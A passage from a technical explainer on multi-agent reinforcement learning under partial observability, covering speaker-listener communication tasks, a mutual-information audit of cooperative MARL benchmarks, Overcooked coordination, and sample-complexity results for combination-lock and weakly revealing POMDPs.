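| Spread | each | own velocity and position, landmarks, other agents' positions, four unused message entries | 18 | other agents' velocities |

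The listener doesn't see the landmarks' colours but doesn't need to, because its observation always lists the landmarks in the same order. In all three tasks, pooling the agents' observations would reveal everything that matters, as in a Dec-MDP. The tasks now have their own package, MPE2, which describes these three as cooperative, but Reference and Spread are strictly POSGs under PettingZoo's default settings, because half of each agent's reward is individual.

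### A listener that ignores the speaker

The speaker could simply use a different symbol for each landmark. Lowe and colleagues found that standard methods, in which each agent learns separately, rarely produced this solution. The best of them, DDPG, brought the listener to the goal in 32% of episodes, and the worst in about 14%. The listener learned to ignore the speaker and wait in the middle of the landmarks, while the DDPG speaker repeated one symbol.

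When the speaker says nothing useful, the listener's best response is to wait at the centroid of the landmarks. With PettingZoo's reward and random landmarks, the average penalty for this is about 0.44 per step, compared with 0.89 for sitting on a landmark chosen at random. The speaker can't gain by changing its symbols unless the listener also changes, because the listener ignores them. The two are stuck in a poor equilibrium, like the Hanabi players who give no meaningful hints.

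Lowe and colleagues suggest that the agents get inconsistent feedback in training. If the speaker sends the right symbol but the listener moves the wrong way, the speaker is penalized for a good choice. Their method, MADDPG, gives each agent a critic that receives all agents' observations and actions during training. With MADDPG, the listener reached the goal in 84% of episodes.

Some of their other tasks give agents a reason to hide information. In one, two agents know which of two landmarks is the target and an adversary doesn't. The agents learned to cover both landmarks so that their positions didn't reveal the target, and they succeeded about 94% of the time.

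### Measuring what an action depends on

A high score doesn't show whether agents used their observations or their memory. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this directly with conditional mutual information in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*.

Mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, is the average amount that knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. It is 0 if the two are independent, and 1 bit if $X$ reveals the result of a fair coin toss. Conditional mutual information is what $X$ adds for somebody who already knows $Z$:

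$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = \sum_{x,y,z} P(x,y,z) \log_2 \frac{P(x,y \mid z)}{P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid z)}.$$

For example, suppose an agent sees two lights, one after the other, each equally likely to be red or green. It then goes left or right. Let $H$ be the first light, $O$ the second and $A$ the action.

| Lights | Agent's rule | $I(O;A)$ | $I(H;A)$ | $I(H;A \mid O)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | go right if the second light is red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
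| independent | go right if the first light is red | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| independent | go right if the lights match | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| match 90% of the time | go right if the second light is red | 1 | 0.53 | 0 |

The last two rows show why the condition matters. In the second-to-last row, the agent needs its memory to compare the lights, although neither light alone predicts its action. In the last row, the agent doesn't use its memory, and the first light predicts its action fairly well only because it resembles the second.

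Tessera and colleagues compare scores and use four measures of this kind. In the table, $H_i$ is what agent $i$ observed and did before the current step, $O_i$ is its current observation and $A_i$ is its action. $J$ is the average total reward, and $T$ is the number of steps.

| Property | Measure |
|---|---|
| value of memory | $J(\text{recurrent}) - J(\text{reactive})$ |
| use of history | $I(H_i; A_i \mid O_i)$ |
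| private information flow | $I(H_i, O_i; A_j \mid H_j, O_j)$ |
| same-step coordination | $I(A_i; A_j \mid O_i, O_j)$ |
| delayed coordination | $\frac1T \sum_t I(H_i; A_j \mid H_j)$ |

They divide each information measure by the uncertainty that remains about the action once the conditions are known, which gives a share between 0 and 1. The delayed measure leaves out agent $j$'s current observation, so it can capture what agent $i$'s earlier actions have just caused agent $j$ to see, such as a new symbol.

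### What changes with the message channel

On the three particle tasks, recurrent policies trained with MAPPO gave these results:

| Task | Symbols | Extra reward from memory | Use of history | Delayed coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10 | 6.50 | about 0.06 | about 0.03 |
| Speaker Listener | 3 | 14.84 | about 0.10 | above 0.15 |
| Spread | none | 2.50 | highest of the three | about 0.12 |

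The rewards aren't comparable between tasks, but the other two columns are. Tessera and colleagues attribute the differences to bottlenecks in the flow of information. With ten symbols, an agent can learn its goal from a detailed message at every step, so it has little need of history. With three symbols and a listener that can't reply, influence runs from speaker to listener. Without messages, agents have to work out from each other's movements who is heading for which landmark.

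This is plausible, but the tasks differ in more than the channel. Reference has two moving agents and 50 combinations of symbol and move, while the listener has only five moves. The narrow channel's three symbols are also enough to name the three landmarks. A cleaner test would vary the number of symbols in a single task.

Memory helps surprisingly much in Speaker Listener. If the speaker uses a different symbol for each landmark and keeps repeating it, the listener's current observation contains everything it needs after the first step. Lowe and colleagues' networks had no memory and still reached the goal in 84% of episodes. One possible explanation is that trained speakers still pick their symbols partly at random. A listener that remembers several symbols can then average out the errors, as an agent can with repeated readings of the two-room sensor. Memory would then help with the policies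 training happened to find, although the task doesn't require it.

### The audit

Tessera and colleagues applied their measures to 37 scenarios. They trained recurrent and reactive policies with both IPPO and MAPPO, ten times each, and tuned the settings for each scenario. They did not run MAPPO on the original Overcooked, where every agent sees the full state. They counted memory as useful if recurrent policies scored significantly higher than reactive ones in a one-sided test at the 5% level and also used their history.

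The information measures need a baseline, because estimates from limited data can be above zero even when the true value is zero. The researchers shuffled each agent's actions within each episode and recalculated the measures. They counted a property as present if the original value was above the average for the shuffled data. They took the highest value over all agents and training methods, so one positive case was enough for a property to count as present.

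| Group of scenarios | Number | Memory useful | Private information flow | Same-step coordination | Delayed coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| particle tasks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original-style maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
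| **total** | **37** | **16** | **26** | **24** | **30** |

SMAX is a simplified reimplementation of the StarCraft battles. In MaBrax, separate agents control different parts of one robot.

Memory was significantly useful in only 16 of the 37 scenarios (43%). The estimated use of history was above the baseline in all 37, so the second condition for useful memory excluded none of them. Tessera and colleagues conclude that policies often track the past without gaining from it, and that success on popular benchmarks rarely requires the reasoning that makes Dec-POMDPs hard.

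Comparing scores gives the most direct evidence, but the scores also depend on how well each kind of network trains. A recurrent policy can ignore its memory, so the best recurrent policy is at least as good as the best reactive one. Yet recurrent policies scored lower in many scenarios, by about 61 points in one OvercookedV2 layout. If memory doesn't improve the score, the task may not need it, or the algorithm may have failed to learn how to use it.

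### Values that should be zero

A more serious problem is that the information measures can overestimate how much a policy uses history. A reactive policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, so its true use of history is zero. But in Overcooked's Coordination Ring layout, the estimated share was 0.17 for reactive policies and 0.09 for recurrent ones.

Private information flow should be zero for every policy in the audit, since each agent acts on its own history and its own random choices. Once $H_j$ and $O_j$ are known, nothing agent $i$ saw can improve a prediction of agent $j$'s action. This is true even when the agents communicate perfectly, because any message agent $j$ has received is already part of its history.

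The positive values must therefore come from approximations and estimation errors. For reactive policies, the researchers replaced the full history with a window of recent steps. Their estimator also compares each sample with similar samples, so it may not fully account for an observation's exact content. Suppose the two lights match 90% of the time, the agent follows only the second, and the analysis records that light incorrectly 10% of the time. The first light then appears to add 0.21 bits, although the agent ignores it.

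Shuffling doesn't correct this error, because it breaks the link between an agent's actions and its current observation as well as its history. The baseline in this example would therefore be close to zero, and the 0.21 bits would look real. A better baseline would keep each action's dependence on the current observation and remove only its other dependencies.

The same reasoning applies to same-step coordination between reactive agents. Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, write the joint policy of agents that act independently as a product:

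$$\pi(a \mid o) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i).$$

Given the observations, such agents can't correlate their actions. Gupta and colleagues give an example in which exactly two of five drones must climb. If all five climb with the same probability, the best they can do is succeed with probability 0.3456, when each climbs with probability 0.4. They would always succeed if two drones always climbed and the other three never did, but the same-step measure would then be zero because their actions wouldn't vary. Recurrent agents can have a positive value because they may have settled their roles earlier in the episode, and those roles can't be inferred from the current observations.

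The delayed measure can be nonzero because it leaves out the observation through which one agent influences another. It still relies on the same kind of estimate and baseline, so the counts of 26, 24 and 30 scenarios are weaker evidence than the 16 scenarios where memory raised the score.

### Overcooked and its redesign

In Overcooked, two cooks in a small grid-world kitchen fetch ingredients, fill pots and deliver dishes for a shared reward. Both cooks see the whole kitchen. Many researchers have used the game to test whether agents can work with unfamiliar partners, and many agents fail.

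In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) examined why. Agents that train only with themselves may never encounter some ordinary situations, such as plates left on several counters. The researchers trained ten agents by self-play, then ten more whose episodes started from situations that had come up when different agents were paired. The second ten never trained with each other, but they practised in a wider range of situations.

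| Layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play with added starts | Cross-play with added starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Cross-play improved greatly in the three layouts where it had been poor. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most failures came from unfamiliar situations rather than incompatible conventions. This explanation fits Forced Coordination well, but a 71-point gap remained in Coordination Ring, so it may be incomplete there.

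Their redesign, OvercookedV2, limits how far each cook can see and can show the current recipe to only one of them. Some layouts include a way to send messages. In others, the cooks must agree on a code during the episode, or one must demonstrate the recipe by cooking it. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a layout of the last kind, where a cook must infer the dish from the ingredients its partner carries and adds to the pot. Gessler and colleagues found that Other-Play helped in some of the new layouts, but every method they tried struggled in many layouts, especially where agents had to adapt to a partner during play.

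In the audit, private information flow appeared in 20% of the original layouts and 82% of the OvercookedV2 layouts. Tessera and colleagues treat this as a check on their measure, since it rose where the designers had hidden information. The check isn't very strong, because the 11 OvercookedV2 layouts include new versions of the five original ones, and at least three of these new versions must be among the nine positive cases. OvercookedV2 also had four training set-ups instead of two, which gave it more chances to produce a positive result.

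Memory didn't help significantly in any OvercookedV2 layout, perhaps partly because the kitchen itself can store information. If the first cook has put an ingredient in the pot, the second can see it there and doesn't need to remember who brought it. But the 61-point loss for recurrent policies occurred in the demonstration layout just described, so training problems probably contributed too.

### The Prediction Game

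Tessera and colleagues designed the Prediction Game for their 2025 paper. Success in it seems to require knowledge of the other agents. Four agents each choose an action and predict what the other three will choose. They see only their two neighbours' previous actions, and their shared reward depends on how many predictions are correct.

The researchers trained recurrent and reactive agents, and "blind" versions of both that received no observations at all. They then replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed rules:

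| Agents | With training partners | With two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| reactive | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| reactive, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Blind agents can do well because agents can make themselves predictable. If each always chooses the same action, the others can learn it in training and don't need to observe it. The agents that could see mostly relied on similar conventions, and their actions depended little on their observations or memory.

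All four kinds of agent did about equally badly with the new partners. Part of the drop may simply be due to poor predictions by the new partners themselves. The reward counts predictions by all four agents, but the fixed rules specify only the new partners' actions, not their predictions. If those partners predicted badly, the score would have fallen even with perfect predictions from the other two.

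The next experiment avoids this difficulty by comparing agents that trained with the fixed partners from the start. These partners repeat each action for a few steps, as in 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, and start with a random offset in each episode. An agent can't tell from a single 1 whether the next action will be 1 or 2. If every action lasts three steps, always predicting a repeat is right two thirds of the time, while an agent that remembers when the last change happened can do better. Recurrent agents learned to predict these partners well, reactive agents did worse, and blind agents failed. The same kind of network can therefore learn to use its history if no convention makes that unnecessary.

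### Why memory helped on StarCraft maps

In the audit, memory was useful on all 12 SMAX maps, including nine modelled on the original SMAC. This seems to conflict with Ellis and colleagues, who found that open-loop policies won many SMAC battles and that little of the hidden information in SMAC was meaningful.

The two studies used different software and compared different policies. SMAX has simpler movement and combat than SMAC, and a different program controls the enemy, so a plan that works in SMAC might fail in SMAX. An open-loop policy receives the time step, which a reactive policy generally doesn't. A recurrent policy can count steps itself. If battles always start in the same way, a recurrent policy could replay a memorised plan and beat a reactive policy without inferring anything about hidden units.

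Memory can also be useful when partial observability isn't meaningful in Ellis and colleagues' sense, because a team task can contain a single-agent memory problem. For example, a unit may benefit from remembering an enemy that has just moved out of sight, even if no teammate has any information it needs.

Finally, as Tessera and colleagues acknowledge, the audit's measures describe the policies that IPPO and MAPPO learned. Another algorithm might find a reactive policy that does just as well, or use information that these policies ignored. Giving the reactive agents a clock would be a simple first test. If they then matched the recurrent agents, the recurrent agents had mainly been using memory to keep time. If they didn't, the recurrent agents were probably remembering something about the battle itself.

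## A game whose observations reveal nothing until the end: how much data learning needs

When an agent in the audit gained nothing from its memory, the task may not have needed memory, or the agent may have failed to learn to use it. In some tasks failure is almost certain, because no learning algorithm can solve them with a realistic amount of data. The standard example works like a combination lock that gives no sign of progress until the last digit is entered.

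### A lock with 20 steps

Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, used such a lock to prove how much data learning can require. A simple version has one agent, two actions and 20 steps:

- The world state is either good or bad, and it starts good.
- At each step, one action is correct and keeps a good state good. The other makes it bad, and it stays bad until the end of the episode.
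- The correct actions are the same in every episode, but the learner doesn't know them.
- The observation shows only the number of the step, so it is identical in both states.
- The agent receives 1 at the end if the state is still good, and 0 otherwise.

Planning is trivial here, since anyone who knows the sequence can open the lock at the first attempt, but learning the sequence is hard. There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possibilities, and a failed episode rules out only the one just tried, because nothing in it indicates which step went wrong. A learner that never repeats a sequence needs about 524,000 episodes on average, and no method can do better.

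If the agent could see the state, it would notice a wrong action immediately and choose the other one in the next episode. It would know the whole sequence after at most 20 episodes.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also make the reward noisy. The correct sequence earns 1 with probability $1/2 + \epsilon$, and every other sequence earns 1 with probability $1/2$. The learner is then like a gambler facing a million slot machines, one of which pays slightly more often than the rest. With $K$ actions and $H$ steps, the learner needs on the order of $K^H/\epsilon^2$ episodes. For the 20-step lock with $\epsilon = 0.1$, their inequality implies that any learner needs more than 25 million episodes to pick the right sequence with probability 1/2.

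The best policy for the lock is open-loop, like the policies that won many SMAC battles. SMAC's rewards during the battle let a learner improve a sequence of actions bit by bit, but the lock gives no reward for a sequence that is correct in every step except the last.

Now suppose two agents operate the lock, each with two actions, and both must choose correctly at every step. There are four joint actions per step and $4^{20} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$ joint sequences. At 1,000 episodes per second, trying every sequence would take about 17 minutes for one agent and about 35 years for two. Neither agent can work out its half alone, because the reward stays at 0 unless its partner is right too. Pooling their observations wouldn't help, since neither observes anything useful.

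### When observations are informative enough

Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, identify a condition that rules out such locks. It concerns the observation function, written as a matrix with one row per observation and one column per state. For a sensor that names the correct one of two states with probability $q$, the matrix is

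$$\mathbb{O} = \begin{pmatrix} q & 1-q \\ 1-q & q \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by a belief gives the probability of each reading. If two different beliefs give the same probabilities, no amount of data from the sensor can distinguish them. This never happens if the rank of the matrix (the number of linearly independent columns) equals the number of states.

Rank alone doesn't show whether the difference is large enough to detect. Liu, Chung and colleagues therefore use the smallest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can shrink a vector:

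$$\sigma_{\min}(\mathbb{O}) = \min_{x \neq 0} \frac{\|\mathbb{O}x\|_2}{\|x\|_2}.$$

They call a problem $\alpha$-weakly revealing if this value is at least $\alpha > 0$ at every step. For the two-state sensor, the singular values are 1 and $|2q-1|$. A sensor that is right 85% of the time therefore has $\alpha = 0.7$, as does one that is wrong 85% of the time, since a learner can reverse its readings. A sensor that is right half the time has $\alpha = 0$, which makes the lock as hard as it is with no sensor.

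A related condition, $\gamma$-observability, compares beliefs directly. For any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$, it requires

$$\|\mathbb{O}b - \mathbb{O}b'\|_1 \ge \gamma\, \|b - b'\|_1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences. For example, suppose one belief gives the left room a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. With the 85% sensor, they predict a reading of "left" with probability 0.78 and 0.5. The gap has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.28, so $\gamma = 0.7$.

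| Sensor for two states | Rank | $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| always right | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| right 85% of the time | 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| right 51% of the time | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| right half the time | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| camera with 10,000 equally likely pictures per state, none shared | 2 | 0.01 | 1 |

The last row shows how the two conditions can differ. Each picture identifies the state with certainty, so $\gamma$ is 1, but $\alpha$ is small because the probability is spread over so many pictures. With $S$ states and $O$ observations, Liu, Chung and colleagues prove that

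$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{S}} \le \gamma \le 4\sqrt{O}\,\alpha,$$

so if one is positive, the other is too.

If there are more states than observations, a single observation can't satisfy either condition. In that case, Liu, Chung and colleagues apply their condition to the observations from $m$ consecutive steps, given the actions taken. In the corridor where agents may share a cell, neither agent sees the lamp when both stand on the left, so $m$ must be at least 2. Two steps are enough because an agent that moves to the middle sees the lamp, which probably hasn't changed.

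Some dependence on these quantities is unavoidable. Liu, Chung and colleagues prove that, for some weakly revealing locks, any algorithm needs at least on the order of $1/(\alpha H)$ episodes, unless trying every sequence takes fewer. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) uses a lock whose sensor usually shows a blank. If the sensor reveals the state with probability 0.001 and the learner gets 19 readings per episode, there is a 62% chance that it sees only blanks in the first 25 episodes. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) modifies the lock to show that the data needed can also grow with the number of possible observations. When it takes observations from $m$ steps to reveal the state, learning can take at least on the order of $A^{m-1}$ episodes for $A$ actions, as if the agent had to open a short blind lock first.

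### Optimism over the models that fit

The algorithm of Liu, Chung and colleagues keeps a set of possible models, each with its own transition function, observation function and starting distribution. Before every episode, it chooses the model from this set and the policy that together give the highest expected reward, and it runs that policy. It then discards every model that fits the data so far much worse than the best-fitting one.

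This optimism makes the learner explore. If the policy earns the reward the model predicts, the learner already has a good policy; otherwise, the data will eventually provide evidence against the model. With a perfect sensor, a wrong first action rules out the half of the locks that start with that action, whereas a failed episode in the blind lock rules out only one.

Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*, extended the method to several agents with arbitrary rewards. Their games are the POSGs of the first section under another name. A central program controls all the agents during training and repeats these steps:

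1. For every deterministic joint policy and every agent, it finds the highest reward that any remaining model predicts for that agent.
2. It treats these numbers as a one-step game in which each agent chooses a complete policy, and calculates an equilibrium of that game.
3. The agents play one episode with the resulting policies, and the program records everybody's observations and actions.
4. It discards the models that fit the records badly.

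At the end, it returns one of the policies from training, chosen at random. The user chooses which type of equilibrium the program calculates in step 2, and this determines what it learns. One option is a Nash equilibrium, in which the agents randomise independently. The other two, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, let the agents use a shared random signal that recommends a policy to each. In a correlated equilibrium, no agent gains by departing from its recommendation after seeing it, whereas in a coarse correlated equilibrium, no agent gains by deciding beforehand to ignore the signal.

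To come within $\epsilon$ of the chosen equilibrium with probability at least 1/2, the method needs a number of episodes proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ and polynomial in $S$, $A$, $O$, $H$ and $1/\alpha$. This number grows far more slowly with $H$ than $A^H$ does. But $A$ and $O$ now count joint actions and joint observations. Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, joint actions, so Liu, Szepesvári and Jin describe the guarantee as polynomial only when the number of agents is small.

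The guarantee covers the amount of data but not the computation. In the four-step tiger problem, step 2 would need a table with $2.1 \times 10^{14}$ joint policies, and step 1 would have to search the remaining models for each entry. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin acknowledge that the method is computationally inefficient. Even with a known model, planning for one partially observing agent is PSPACE-complete, as explained in the section on the tiger problem. The blind lock, by contrast, needs an enormous amount of data but hardly any planning.

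### When only the other player can see

With several agents, the weakly revealing condition can require each agent's own observations to be informative about the state, or it can require this only of the pooled observations. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin need only the weaker, pooled version. In the corridor where agents can't share a cell, agent 1 has ten possible observations for twelve states, so its own observation matrix can't have full rank. But every state produces a different pair of observations, so the pooled matrix has $\alpha = 1$. Kuhn poker also has $\alpha = 1$, because the two players' observations together reveal both cards.

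The pooled condition is enough here because the training program records every player's observations. The condition doesn't help a player who has to learn from only its own observations. Suppose player 1 operates the blind lock while player 2 sees the state but can't affect anything. The pooled observations reveal the state perfectly, but player 1 still has to try about half a million sequences.

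Liu, Szepesvári and Jin prove a stronger version of this. They construct two-player zero-sum games in which the pooled observations have $\alpha = 1$, the opponent follows a fixed deterministic policy, and the learner knows that policy and the transition function. Only the observation function is unknown. Even so, the learner's total shortfall from the reward it could guarantee against any opponent can grow in proportion to the number of episodes until that number is exponential in the size of the game.

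Replays remove the obstacle by letting every player see the others' observations and actions after each episode, as players of StarCraft and Dota often can. The total shortfall after $k$ episodes then grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$, so the average shortfall per episode tends to zero whatever the opponents do. However, this shortfall is relative to the best reward the learner can guarantee, which may be far less than it could earn against a weak opponent. The result also fails in general if the pooled observations reveal the state only over two or more steps.

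### Sharing during play

Replays make up for missing data, but the agents still have to compute good policies. For a single agent, $\gamma$-observability makes this manageable. New observations keep correcting the agent's belief, so older ones soon stop mattering and it can act nearly optimally using only a short window of recent history.

This doesn't carry over directly to several agents. Liu and Zhang prove that computing even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard if the pooled observations are $\gamma$-observable but the agents share no information. It is also PSPACE-hard if they share information but the observations aren't $\gamma$-observable. Both results hold even for teams and two-player zero-sum games.

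Pooled observations that reveal the state don't make a problem easy if the agents can't share them. Any hard single-agent POMDP can be given a second agent that sees the state but can neither act nor communicate. The pooled observations are then perfect, but the first agent's problem is as hard as before. A team that shares everything can also face a hard problem, because it acts like one agent, and one agent with poor observations already faces a hard problem.

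Liu and Zhang therefore assume both, and cover five patterns of sharing:

| What the agents share | What stays private |
|---|---|
| everything, at once | nothing |
| everything, one step late | each agent's latest observation |
| agent 1's observations at once, agent 2's one step late, all past actions | agent 2's latest observation |
| agent 1's observations and actions at once, agent 2's observations $d$ steps late; only agent 1 affects the state | agent 2's last $d$ observations |
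| all observations, $d$ steps late; nobody affects the state | each agent's last $d$ observations |

In all five, the common information determines the probability of each combination of world state and private information, whatever policies the agents have used. The corridor without sharing lacks this property, because what agent 1 should infer when agent 2 disappears depends on agent 2's policy. If agent 2 shared its observations and actions one step late, agent 1 would know the lamp's earlier state and wouldn't have to infer it from agent 2's move.

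The amount of common information still grows exponentially if everybody remembers everything. Liu and Zhang's algorithm keeps only a recent window of it, then plans backwards over the possible windows and looks for an equilibrium in prescriptions at each one. When it has to learn the model as well, its running time and the number of episodes are both at most

$$(AO)^{C\gamma^{-4}\log\frac{SHO}{\gamma\epsilon}}\,\log\frac1\delta,$$

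where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and $C$ is a constant. This is the quasi-polynomial guarantee from the section on the rescuers, and the number of steps $H$ appears only inside a logarithm in the exponent. But the bound is very sensitive to the quality of the observations. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.7 to 0.35 makes $\gamma^{-4}$ sixteen times as large, from about 4 to about 67. The result shows that sharing can make learning tractable in principle, though the bound is no guide to how many episodes a real system would need.

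The algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium in teams and two-player zero-sum games, and a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium in other games. For a team, that may be a poor result, like the rescuers' equilibrium worth −314. Finding the best joint policy requires maximising over all the agents' prescriptions together, which is NP-hard at a single step even with two agents. Liu and Zhang show that the maximisation becomes manageable under any of three conditions:

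- Only one agent affects the state at each step, and the reward is a sum of separate terms for each agent's action.
- The agents form a hierarchy in which each knows everything that those below it know.
- The problem splits into separate parts, one per agent.

The agents hardly interact under the last condition, so the second condition is probably the most useful for teams whose members depend on each other.

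### Which earlier events matter for the future

These results all assume a world state that summarises the past. Altabaa and Yang drop this assumption in *On the Role of Information Structure in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They describe a problem as a graph, with an arrow from one event to a later one if the first directly affects the second. Like the information structures in the section on Witsenhausen's problem, the graph includes what each agent knows when it acts. Altabaa and Yang use it to study how much data learning needs.

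Altabaa and Yang look for the smallest set of variables, hidden or visible, that separates past observations from future ones. Someone who knew these variables would learn nothing more about the future from the past observations. In a Dec-POMDP, the world state is enough. If each observation depended on the last three world states, the set would need two consecutive states, so a problem with 12 states could have up to 144 combinations. Altabaa and Yang prove an upper bound on the data needed, which is lower when these variables can take fewer values. The bound applies to finding a near-optimal joint policy in a team and an approximate equilibrium in a game.

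A small separating set doesn't guarantee that a problem can be learned from little data. In the blind lock, the state separates the past from the future and has only two values, yet learning takes exponentially many episodes. Altabaa and Yang's guarantee therefore covers only problems that also meet a condition on how reliably a learner can predict future observations from past ones. Like the optimistic methods above, their algorithm reduces the data needed but not the computation. Liu and Zhang point out that it relies on calculations that are intractable in general.

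The model also separates what the agents see when they act from what the learning algorithm sees. Most theoretical models treat the two as the same, although centralised training depends on the difference.

### Learning alone when only the rewards are shared

In May 2026, Jordan and Kamgarpour's *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* gave a guarantee for agents that share nothing during training or play. Each agent sees only its own observations, actions and rewards, though all must run the same algorithm. Unlike the agents in Yang and Doan's proof, these agents must estimate from data how good each action is.

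The price is a narrower class of games. Jordan and Kamgarpour make these assumptions:

- **Decoupled dynamics.** Each agent has its own local state, which only its own actions affect, and its observations depend only on that state. Agents influence each other only through their rewards.
- **A potential.** There is one function of the joint state and action that changes by exactly as much as an agent's reward whenever that agent alone changes its state or action. In a team, the shared reward is such a function.
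- **Filter stability.** If an agent starts from two different beliefs, then takes the same action and receives the same observation, the gap between the beliefs shrinks by at least a factor of $1-\rho$.
- **Varied data.** Every observation has a probability of at least $\beta$ in every state, and the policies used in training visit the situations that matter for a best response often enough.

Filter stability and $\gamma$-observability both let an agent forget old observations, but for nearly opposite reasons. Under $\gamma$-observability, new observations are informative enough to correct an outdated belief. Filter stability requires noisy observations and a state that changes randomly enough for the past to stop mattering. The lock violates filter stability because one wrong action at the start still matters at the end.

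Each agent treats a window of its last $m$ observations, with the actions between them, as the state. It plays many episodes with a fixed policy, choosing some actions at random, and estimates what follows each window and the resulting reward. It then calculates the value of each action, working backwards from the last step, and moves its policy slightly towards the best action. Small changes prevent the agents from cycling through responses to each other's latest policies.

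Planning with windows instead of whole histories changes an agent's expected total reward by at most $4H^2(1-\rho)^{m-1}$. With a long enough window and enough episodes, at least one of the joint policies produced in training is an approximate Nash equilibrium with high probability. The data and computing time needed are quasi-polynomial, provided that the constant measuring how well training covers the important situations isn't too large. Most importantly, they don't grow exponentially with the number of agents, unlike in the methods of Liu, Szepesvári and Jin and of Liu and Zhang. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave open which games have a small coverage constant.

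Their first experiment has two users sharing a radio channel for six steps. Each user can wait or transmit, and has a queue that is empty or holds a packet. A user with a packet earns 0.65 for transmitting alone, 0.5 for waiting and 0.3 if both transmit. Each user's observation of its own queue is correct only 55% of the time.

The game is small enough to calculate exactly how much a user could gain by deviating. This gain fell by a factor of between ten and a hundred in about 20 rounds of training, then levelled off. Longer memory windows reduced it further, up to a window of five, which gave the same result as remembering everything. Each round used 100,000 episodes, so even this small game took about two million episodes.

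The pattern fits the theory, but the method worked much better in this game than the proof guarantees. Jordan and Kamgarpour calculate that $\rho$ is about 0.004, which puts the bound on the error above 140 for windows shorter than the whole episode. No user can earn more than 6 in total, so the bound is almost uninformative here.

In the second experiment, two robots cross a small grid through a narrow passage. They lose reward for sharing a cell before they reach the goal, and each observes its own position correctly only a little more than half the time. Filter stability doesn't hold, because a robot that is certain it has reached the goal remains certain whatever it observes. The robots together scored about −19 with a window of one observation, 5.15 with two, and 5.32 with three. A little memory helped them coordinate, but how close they came to an equilibrium is unknown, because calculating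 that would have meant considering about $2.8 \times 10^{15}$ histories per robot.
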